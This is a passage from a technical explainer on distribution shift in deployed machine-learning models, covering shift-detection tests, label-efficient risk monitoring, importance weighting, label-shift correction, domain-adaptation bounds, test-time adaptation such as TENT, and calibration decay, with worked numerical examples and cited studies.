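2. Average the similarity over pairs of old inputs, pairs of new inputs, and mixed pairs, then compute MMD² = old pairs + new pairs − 2 × mixed pairs. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. With averages of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the result is 0.20. Without a shift, it should be close to zero.
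3. Shuffle the "old" and "new" tags at random and recompute the figure, say 999 times. If 12 of the shuffled figures are at least 0.20, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. A developer with 1,000 of each can train it on half of these 2,000 inputs and test it on the other 1,000. If nothing has changed, it should get about 500 right by chance. It would get 540 or more right only about 0.6% of the time, so such a score would be good evidence of a shift.

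In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. They changed the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating images and removing some images of one class, and varied how many images they changed. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
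|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the deployed model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Separate tests on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kernel test on pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Kernel test on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The method in the top row did best overall, and it is convenient because it uses the model already in service. For each image, the developer records the model's probability for each of the ten classes, then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class. Because any of the ten tests could give a false alarm, the developer declares a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

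The averages hide large differences between shifts. This method always detected the shift with 20 images when every new image was from one class and some were also distorted. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one class, the method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. It detected light noise 10% of the time even with 10,000 images.

Tests can detect a large shift from a small batch of data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to another, and one network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the change in most batches of 16 images, while other tests needed larger batches. However, their detection rate covers only shifted batches, so a test that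 always reported a shift would score 100%.

### Harmless alarms and invisible harm

A statistically significant shift may have no practical importance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their methods detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a harmless shift between MNIST's own training and test sets (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), where the sixes slant differently.

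With large samples, tests more often detect shifts that barely affect a model's performance. If half of all customers used a phone last month and 50.3% do now, the difference between samples of a million customers from each month would be more than four standard errors, but few models would perform noticeably worse.

Missing a harmful shift is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one. No test of the inputs can detect a concept shift that leaves them unchanged, as when the same mix of loan applicants defaults more often in a recession. A test on a model's class probabilities can also miss changes in the inputs, because different inputs may produce the same probabilities.

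Dolin and colleagues propose first testing whether the data has changed, and testing performance only if it has. This saves labels when the data is stable, but a bank that tested only its inputs would never run the performance test in the recession. They therefore also propose comparing inputs and labels together, which again requires labels.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful using fewer labels. A classifier is trained to tell old inputs from new ones, and people label only the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this meant labeling 0.1% to 1% of the new images. But the check measures the original model's performance only on the most unusual inputs. If these are 1% of all inputs and the model gets half of them wrong, they add only half a percentage point to its overall error rate.

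### How many labels a rise in error takes

Suppose a model has had an error rate of 8% and the developer wants to know whether it has risen to 10%. The usual design limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and sets the power, the chance of detecting a real rise, at 80%. The standard normal distribution gives the multipliers 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of labelled cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.08 × 0.92) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,220

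In 1,220 cases, the developer would expect about 98 errors at the old rate and 122 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 114 errors. Detecting a rise to 9% would take about 4,700 cases.

If staff can label 20 cases a day, 1,220 labels take 61 days. Some labels also arrive late. For the subscriber model that Leest and colleagues tested, it took 37 days to find out whether a user had left. The two delays together come to 98 days. At 1,000 predictions a day, the model would make about 1,960 extra mistakes before the developer had the evidence.

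The wait is much longer when the outcome is rare. At the two British breast-screening services described earlier, screening found cancer in 73 of 9,266 women. To detect a rise in the share of missed cancers from 8% to 10%, the services would need about 1,220 women with cancer, which means screening about 155,000 women.

### DDM and ADWIN

Programs that process a continuous stream of cases often use a running monitor instead of a single test. João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in 2004. After each labelled case i, it updates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It stores the values from the point where p + s was lowest, and signals a change when

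pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

If the error rate is a steady 8% for 10,000 cases and then rises to 10%, DDM needs roughly 4,000 more cases to signal the change, leaving aside chance fluctuations. After 100,000 steady cases, it needs about 9,600. New errors raise the overall error rate more slowly after a longer steady period, much as long training slowed STAGGER's recovery.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old results. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of n recent results and tries cutting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

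√[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

it drops the older part. The number δ controls how often it does so by mistake.

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 older predictions at 93% accuracy, ADWIN would need about 60 newer ones at 61% accuracy to detect the drop, so it would have caught a fall like Instacart's quickly. But detecting a rise in error from 8% to 10% would take about 39,000 cases on each side of the cut, or about 13,000 with a refined formula that uses the variance of the results. ADWIN needs so many more than 1,220 cases partly because it does not treat the 8% as known and partly because it guards against false alarms at every possible cut.

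### Checking continuously without more false alarms

The test with 1,220 cases has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the developer fixes that number in advance and looks at the result once. Someone who runs a separate 5% test every month for a year has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the similar problem of recalculating an ordinary confidence bound as data arrive. The bound was supposed to fail 10% of the time, but the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the permitted error among the checks restores the guarantee but makes the test much less sensitive, because the division ignores how much data successive checks share.

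Their solution raises an alarm when

lower bound on the current risk > upper bound on the source risk + tolerance

The lower bound is valid at all times at once, so the developer can look after every case. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is above 8%. The gambler starts with 1 unit, which grows by a factor of 1.23 after each error and shrinks by a factor of 0.98 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 8%, the average factor is

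0.08 × 1.23 + 0.92 × 0.98 = 1

so the bet is fair. A gambler in a fair game who cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the developer raises the alarm at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 5%. With an error rate of 10% from the start, the gambler gets there after about 1,200 cases on average. The lower bound is the smallest error rate against which such a gambler has not yet won 20 units.

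This is about as quick as the fixed test, but only because the factors suit a rise to exactly 10%. The source risk is also uncertain in practice. With 1,000 labelled source cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas used an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error. They also allowed a tolerance of 5 points, so an alarm required the lower bound on the current risk to be about 7.5 points above the measured source error.

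One experiment allowed a digit classifier's error rate to rise by up to 10 points before raising an alarm. Of the distortions tested, only moving the digit within the frame consistently caused an alarm, although to people this looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph. Of three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently made the sets miss the correct label too often. A test for changes in the inputs might have raised an alarm for all of these distortions.

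A different bound extends the guarantee to a distribution that keeps changing. The guarantee then applies to the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk again delays the alarm. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any of them does. But this weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm. That is only 20 steps when δ = 0.05, so δ has to be far smaller. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

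These tests can use labels that arrive late, but the labelled cases have to be representative, which a lender's accepted applicants are not.

### Combining a few labels with model predictions

When labels are scarce, another model can supply substitutes. In prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a helper model labels all the new cases and people label a few of them. The estimated risk is

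η × (risk by helper labels, unlabelled cases) + (risk by true labels − η × risk by helper labels, labelled cases)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the helper. Let η be 1, and suppose that the helper's labels put the error rate at 14% on the unlabelled cases. On the cases that people labelled, the helper's labels give 13% and the true labels 10%. The helper's figure seems to be 3 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 14 + (10 − 13) = 11%.

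The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the helper is poor. A good helper also makes it more precise. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and a true error rate of 10%, the labelled case alone gives an estimate with a variance of 0.09. If the helper's labels lead to the wrong verdict on 4% of cases, equally often in each direction, the variance falls to about 0.046. If they do so on 15% of cases, it rises to about 0.16. The method therefore adjusts η from past data, using

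η = Cov(true loss, helper loss) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(helper loss)]

where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases. If the helper's labels say nothing about the true loss, the covariance is zero and the method ignores them.

The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without assuming anything about the helper's quality or the kind of shift. It needs some true labels at every step, from the same distribution as the unlabelled cases. Zhang and colleagues mostly set the limit at 25%, which is high for an alarm that could take a model out of service.

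The helper made detection moderately faster. In a test on photographs with gradually increasing noise, the average risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor with a helper raised the alarm at about step 760 and the one that used only true labels at about step 800, so the helper shortened the delay by a fifth. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with a helper and 530 with only true labels. Better helpers saved more time. The average alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest helper.

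### Estimating accuracy without labels

If no labels are available, a developer can estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is calibrated, three predictions with confidences of 95%, 85% and 60% should be right 80% of the time on average. Garg and colleagues developed a variant that does not require calibrated probabilities. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals the model's accuracy on source data. If the model is right on 92% of source cases, and 92% of its source predictions have a confidence above 70%, the threshold is 70%. If only 80% of its target predictions exceed that threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 80%. Garg and colleagues also proved that no such estimate can work for every shift.

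Both methods assume that a given confidence is associated with the same accuracy in the target as in the source. The clinic where positive results rose from 18% to 45% shows what happens if this is wrong. A positive result there used to be right 50% of the time and a negative one 98.8%, so average confidence now gives an estimated accuracy of

0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 98.8% ≈ 77%

This estimate is correct for the covariate shift described earlier, but the true figure is 90% for the label shift and 63% for the concept shift. A label-free estimate is therefore most useful for deciding where to collect the first few labels.

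### Tracing the cause

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether to repair the data feed, retrain the model or do nothing. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a diagram of what influences what, from the customers through the data pipeline to the model and the decisions based on it. An engineer would use it to find which team's part of the system introduced the change, then which component, and whether a change in the outside world could explain it instead.

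A company's younger users might average 12 sessions a week and its older users 6. If the share of younger users falls from two-thirds to one-third, average activity falls from 10 sessions to 8, even though each group behaves as before. The map has an arrow from age to activity, and the new age mix explains the whole fall. If activity had fallen while the age mix stayed the same, the engineer would look for something that changed activity within the age groups, or for a recording problem in the pipeline, such as a failed job.

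Real systems have many arrows, so the paper suggests a calculation based on Shapley values, which divide a total among its causes. The calculation replaces last month's relations with this month's, a few at a time, and credits each one with the part of the shift that it reproduces. The proposal is sensible but untested, because the paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. It also calls for tracing individual records through the whole system, which existing tools do not usually do.

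Counterfactual model testing, which the same group published in 2026, does have results. It takes old cases with known labels and alters them to match current conditions. If the pipeline's logs show that age is now missing for 60% of users, the method deletes age from 60% of the old cases. It also gives more weight to old cases that resemble current users on the inputs that still work. Running the model on the altered cases gives an estimate of its current performance. Running it again with the ages restored shows how much a repair would help.

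Leest and colleagues tested this on public data sets in which the population had changed, and they added simulated faults. The table shows the average error of the estimated F1 score, in points out of 100, when the fault was missing data.

| Data | Assuming no change | Reweighting old cases only | Recreating faults and population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark data sets | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
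| Subscribers leaving a music service | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Loan defaults | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The full method was clearly better in the first two rows, but on loans it was slightly worse than assuming that nothing had changed. The comparison also favours the method, because the researchers gave it a list of the faults they had introduced. When they added four faults at once and listed only some of them, the estimates got worse with each fault they withheld.

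They then followed the subscriber model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, the largest visible change was that user profiles failed to load for many users, but repairing this would have helped little, and correcting a mislabelled payment type would have helped most. In week 12, the largest visible change was out-of-date activity data, and repairing it would have lowered the F1 score.

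The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. None of the simulated faults had caused the fall. Because labels took 37 days to arrive, a company relying on these estimates would have learned of it more than five weeks later.

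## Correcting for shift without new labels

The music service waits 37 days to learn who has left, but it receives new inputs every day. Several methods use such unlabelled inputs to correct a model. Researchers call much of this work domain adaptation. As the survey by Tamang and colleagues uses the term, it implies that the developer has inputs but no labels from the target, and that these inputs overlap with those from the source. Each method also depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

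### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the source cases have the right labels but occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting some cases more than others. The target risk is a sum over every possible input x and label y:

R(f, Q) = Σ q(x) × q(y | x) × loss(f(x), y)

Replacing q(y | x) with p(y | x), which is the same under covariate shift, then multiplying and dividing by p(x), gives

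R(f, Q) = Σ p(x) × p(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(f(x), y)

This is an average of the losses on source cases, each weighted by w(x) = q(x) / p(x), the input's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source.

In the earlier example with two groups, A falls from 80% of cases to 30% and B rises from 20% to 70%. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for B. With error rates of 5% and 20%, the weighted error on source cases is

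0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20% = 15.5%

which is the error rate in the target. A developer can use the weights to estimate a model's error, as here, or to train a new model on the weighted loss.

Real inputs rarely fall into two distinct groups, so the developer usually has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in shift detection. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, w(x) is the probability that an input is new divided by the probability that it is old. For a case from group B, these probabilities are 78% and 22%, which again gives a weight of 3.5.

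Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which for 1,000 source cases is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

The weighted sample carries about as much information as 390 cases from the target, because the 200 cases from B now make up 70% of the total weight.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out when weighting is worthwhile in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). If the model cannot match the true relation, as when a straight line has to fit a curve, w(x) is the best weight in large samples. If it can, equal weights are best, because the same rule is right everywhere and weighting only wastes data.

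In moderate samples, the best choice lies between no weighting and full weighting. Taking the square root of each weight in the example would treat group B as 43% of the target instead of 70%, but raise the effective sample size to about 750. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) averages models fitted with different degrees of correction, so the developer does not have to pick one.

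### When the weights explode

Weights are large for cases that are common in the target but rare in the source. If a group makes up 0.1% of the source and 30% of the target, each of its source cases gets a weight of 300, and a single wrong label can distort the result. If the source has no cases from the group, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

Large weights are much more likely when there are many features. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) consider d independent features with bell-shaped distributions and move the mean of each by s standard deviations. The effective sample size is then the actual size multiplied by exp(−d × s²). If each mean moves by half a standard deviation, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 779 with one feature, 82 with ten and 7 with twenty. In their example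 the label depends only on the first feature, so the other nineteen reduce the effective sample size even though they are irrelevant to the prediction.

An obvious remedy is to drop irrelevant features before weighting. Maia Polo and Vicente tried this with decision trees on ten data sets, most of which they had padded with random noise to 32 features. Selecting features and then weighting generally gave lower errors than weighting on all the features, even when they used the true weights. However, they kept only the simulations in which training on the target would have helped most. They also did not try selecting features without weighting, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

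Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, use a neural network to compress the inputs into a few learned features, then compute the weights from those. With n training cases, their bound on the excess error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−β / (2β + d))

apart from logarithms, where d is the number of features and β measures how smooth the relations are. With β = 2 and five learned features, halving the bound takes about 23 times as many cases. With 100 raw inputs, it takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as many. These are upper limits on the error, so the practical difference may be much smaller. On six data sets, learning features and then weighting had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared.

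If the network discards information that helps predict the label, the relation between the remaining features and the label can differ between source and target, even if covariate shift held for the original inputs.

Much of the theory also doesn't cover the hardest cases. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly. The weights in the bell-curve example have no upper limit, and a developer with real data would have to estimate them.

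### Why weights can fade in neural networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 passes through the training data there was no clear relation between the class weights and the networks' answers.

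Weights matter when a model has to trade some errors against others. A straight line that cannot fit every point must miss somewhere, and the weights influence where. A large network can fit every training case, so it has nothing to trade. The usual logarithmic loss then makes the weights fade. For a case that the network gets right by a large margin m, this loss is roughly e^(−m), and

256 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5))

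because the natural logarithm of 256 is about 5.5. A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. Training keeps increasing the margins to reduce the loss, and once they are in the hundreds, 5.5 makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this fading.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights lose their effect because of the loss, not the size of the network. They propose losses that fall more slowly than the logarithmic loss as the margin m grows, such as 1/m. Since 256/m = 1/(m/256), a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin is. In their image experiments, the new loss raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over the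 weighted logarithmic loss.

Weighting can still be useful in practice despite Byrd and Lipton's result. When they adapted the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, its answers took over 100 passes through the training data to settle under the more extreme weights, and developers usually stop after three or four. Penalising large parameters also preserved some of the effect of weighting, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training. But the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty or the length of training, neither of which is related to the size of the shift.

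### The confusion-matrix correction for label shift

Under label shift, the developer only needs to know how common each answer has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate this from the model's own predictions. Take the medical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and let π be the unknown share of patients with the disease. The test still flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so

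share of positive results = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

If 11.6% of results are positive, then π = (0.116 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 2%, as in the earlier case where the disease had become rarer. The calculation uses no new diagnoses.

We can then use the estimate to correct individual predictions. Ill patients are 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 times as common as in the source, and healthy ones are 0.98/0.90 = 1.09 times as common. In the source, a positive result meant even odds of disease. Multiplying those odds by 0.2/1.09 gives about 0.18 to 1, which is the correct probability of 15.5%.

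The same method works for any number of classes. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source cases that belong to class j and that the model assigns to class i. Let μ list the shares of target cases that the model assigns to each class, and let w list the ratios q(y)/p(y). Then

μ = C × w, so w = C⁻¹ × μ

This correction works only if the shift is label shift, the source data include every class found in the target data, and the model's confusion matrix is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if the model cannot tell two classes apart, but the model may otherwise be inaccurate or badly calibrated.

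A weaker model makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 patients, the 11.6% has a margin of error of about 2 points. Dividing by 0.8 gives a margin of 2.5 points for π, which is larger than the 2% estimate itself. With 10,000 patients, the margin for π falls to 0.8 points, but it would be almost 5 points for a test with 60% sensitivity and specificity. The estimate for a rare class can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set that class's weight to zero.

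They also retrained networks with the estimated weights and improved accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after simulated label shifts. But they trained for only ten passes on CIFAR-10, and Byrd and Lipton later found that some networks need up to 200 passes before their accuracy settles. Adjusting the probabilities directly, as in the medical example, avoids the fading but requires a model that was calibrated on the source data.

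A numerical answer, such as the length of a hospital stay, has no fixed list of classes from which to build a matrix. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes estimating weights for such answers as comparatively underexplored.

### How the correction fails under concept shift

When the new illness reached the clinic, 45% of results were positive although only 10% of patients had the disease. The test's specificity had fallen to 60%, but the formula still assumes 90%, so it returns

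(0.45 − 0.1) / 0.8 ≈ 44%

The correction then raises the stated probability of a positive result being correct, from 50% to 87.5%. The true probability is 20%, so the doctors would have been better off with the uncorrected figure.

As a check, Lipton and colleagues suggest that the developer apply the estimated weights to the source cases and compare them with the target inputs. If label shift explains the change, the two sets should match apart from chance differences. At this clinic they would always match, because the only input is a yes-or-no result and the formula sets π to fit it. If the clinic also recorded temperatures and blood counts, the comparison might reveal patients who resemble neither the ill nor the healthy people in the source.

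### The adaptation bound

Ideally, a guarantee would cover every kind of shift. The best-known attempt comes from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For a model f from a set H of candidate models, each of which answers yes or no, they proved that

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + D + λ

R(f, P) is the model's error rate in the source, which the developer can measure. D compares the inputs of the two settings. Any two models in H disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases, and D is the largest difference between those shares for any pair. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate D, at least in principle. Finally, λ is the smallest total error, source plus target, of any single model in H:

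λ = minimum over h in H of [R(h, P) + R(h, Q)]

It is small only if one model can do well in both settings.

To prove the bound, let h be the model with the smallest total error. Wherever f is wrong in the target, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so f's target error is at most h's target error plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most D higher in the target than in the source. In the source, f and h disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

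Calculating λ requires target labels, because λ includes an error rate in the target. The clinic where positive results rose from 18% to 45% is an example. If the test result is the only input, H contains four rules: trust the test, reverse it, call everyone ill, or call nobody ill. The table gives the bound for trusting the test under each of the three explanations for the rise.

| Explanation | Source error | D | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
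|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 10% | 27% | 33% | 70% | 23% |
| Label shift | 10% | 27% | 20% | 57% | 10% |
| Concept shift | 10% | 27% | 20% | 57% | 37% |

The source error and D are the same in every row, although the actual error varies from 10% to 37%. The bound holds each time but is far too loose to help a doctor. Even λ does not distinguish label shift from concept shift here. Under concept shift, the rule with the smallest total error is to call nobody ill. That rule is wrong for 10% of patients in both settings and is medically useless.

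### Features that look alike in both settings

The bound has been influential mainly because it suggests a way to train models. If a network's features have the same distribution in the source and the target, D is zero for any classifier that uses them. In domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, one part of the network computes features, a second predicts the label from them, and a third predicts from them whether the input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the features to make the label easier to predict and the input's origin harder to predict. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, this method matches only the distribution of the features, so it can use unlabelled target inputs.

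The method can make D small while λ grows unnoticed. Suppose half of the animals in each setting are cats and half are dogs. A network could give the source's cats the same features as the target's dogs, and the source's dogs the same features as the target's cats. The source error and D would both be zero, but every prediction in the target would be wrong. Any classifier's source and target errors on these features add up to 100%, but detecting this would require target labels.

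When label frequencies differ, matching the features guarantees errors. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, any classifier that uses them gives positive answers equally often in both. Suppose that 10% of source patients and 44% of target patients are ill. A classifier that is perfect in the source flags 10% of patients there, so it also flags 10% in the target and misses at least 34 of the 44 ill patients in every 100. In general,

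source error + target error ≥ |q(ill) − p(ill)|

Han Zhao and colleagues proved a related result in 2019. Under pure label shift, a classifier that is perfect in the source stays perfect without adaptation, so all of these errors come from matching the features. One remedy is to weight the source classes by their estimated target frequencies before matching, but estimating those frequencies requires an assumption about the shift, as the confusion-matrix correction does.

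### Test-time adaptation with TENT

Importance weighting and feature matching both use source data, which a hospital that buys a finished model may not have. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model during use from the incoming inputs alone. The standard example is TENT, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021. It reduces the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

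entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of each class. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33.

TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers, which keep internal signals on a common scale by computing

output = a × (signal − mean) / standard deviation + b

The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data. For each new batch of images, TENT recomputes them from the batch, measures the entropy of the predictions, and adjusts a and b slightly to lower that entropy. The a and b values make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

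Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on the new inputs can undo simple changes in them. Suppose a signal has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear photographs, and fog halves the signal, so its mean falls to 5 and its standard deviation to 1. A foggy image with a signal of 7 is two standard deviations above the new mean, but 1.5 standard deviations below the old one. If the layer uses the new mean and standard deviation, it gives the image the same value it would have had without fog.

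On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest artificial corruptions, TENT cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation without lowering the entropy reduced it to 17.3%, almost nine-tenths of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the error rate was 67.2% without adaptation, 42.6% with recomputation alone and 37.3% with TENT.

### Collapse over long runs

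A network can reach zero entropy by giving every image the same answer with complete confidence. TENT's small adjustments don't bring the network close to this over a short run, but errors can reinforce themselves because each adjustment makes the network more confident in answers that may be wrong.

Qin Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by running 15 kinds of corruption one after another on CIFAR-100 images without resetting the network. TENT averaged an error rate of 60.9%, compared with 46.4% for the same network without adaptation. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation alone gave 35.4%. Their own method, CoTTA, averages the network's parameters over time and occasionally restores some to their original values. Its error rate was 32.5%.

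Methods that adapt a network without new labels can fail over long periods. In 2023, Ori Press and colleagues tested them on corruptions that kept changing for much longer than in earlier tests, and all but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that was not adapted. Resetting the adapting network to its original state at regular intervals worked at least as well as the best of these methods.

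Three methods from 2025 made further progress against collapse. COME makes the network keep some of its uncertainty about unreliable images instead of pushing every prediction towards certainty. Ranked entropy minimisation hides progressively more of each image and trains the network to be less certain when more is hidden, which prevents it from becoming completely confident about everything. ReservoirTTA keeps several adapted versions of a model and chooses between them as conditions return, much as Widmer and Kubat's later program did. Their developers report stable results on long sequences, but those sequences consist largely of artificially corrupted images from standard collections.

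Methods that normalise each batch can also have trouble when label frequencies change. Suppose a signal is 10 for dogs and 0 for cats. In an evenly mixed batch the mean is 5, and subtracting it leaves dogs at 5 and cats at -5. If a camera sends a batch containing only dogs, the mean is 10, and subtracting it removes the signal that identified them. Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues found in 2023 that networks were more stable in such conditions when their normalisation did not depend on the rest of the batch.

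None of these repairs addresses concept shift. When fever became a sign of Covid-19, lowering the entropy of a sepsis model's predictions could only have strengthened the link it had learned between fever and sepsis. Developers also have to choose how fast a model should adapt, usually without target labels for comparing the options. DomainBed exposed the same problem in training methods. Hao Zhao and colleagues reported in 2023 that such settings were very hard to choose, and that even with the best settings, no method they tested could handle all the common kinds of shift.

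## Uncertainty and abstention under shift

Test-time adaptation methods such as TENT adjust a model to make it more confident. Abstention is a more cautious use of confidence, in which a system withholds its answer on doubtful cases and passes them to a person. To do this, the system has to compute a score for each case that shows whether its answer is likely to be wrong.

### Low confidence, unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

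A model can be wrong even when its confidence is high or the input is familiar. The table shows some possible results for a classifier trained on photographs to tell cats from dogs.

| Input | Confidence | Familiar? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat and a dog together | Low | Yes | Defensible either way |
| Cartoon of a cat | High | No | Right |
| Aeroplane | High | No | Wrong |
| Cat that looks much like a dog | High | Yes | Wrong |

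Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the aeroplane example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, pointing out that an aeroplane may happen to have a feature that separates dogs from cats. They also tested real photographs like the one in the top row, and found that networks trained on ImageNet were less confident about ImageNet photographs that fit several labels. Confidence scores separated these photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.

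Concept shift can make a right answer wrong without changing the model's confidence or how familiar the input looks. In April 2020, a patient with a fever from COVID-19 could look just like many patients in a sepsis model's training data, so the model could be confident but wrong.

### How calibration decays

A confidence threshold set before a shift is useful afterwards only if a given confidence still goes with about the same accuracy. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bands by confidence and computes

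ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the two groups with error rates of 5% (A) and 20% (B), a model that gives 92% confidence for every case is perfectly calibrated while group B makes up 20% of cases. When B grows to 70%, accuracy falls to 84.5% but confidence stays at 92%, so the ECE rises from zero to 7.5 points. A model that gave 95% for group A and 80% for group B would have stayed calibrated.

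Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this decay on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They tested remedies including temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence is 98%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 88%. Developers choose the constant on held-out source data. Another remedy was an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points.

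| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 or more | 10.2 | 16.4 or more |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 or more | 7.2 | 12.9 or more |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 or more | 3.2 | 5.3 or more |

The figures are in percentage points and cover all the distorted versions of each test set. Calibration got worse as the distortions got stronger with every method Ovadia and colleagues used. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but lost much of its benefit under strong distortion, because the constant it fits to the source data may not suit the target data. On ad-click data, temperature scaling did slightly worse than no correction. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

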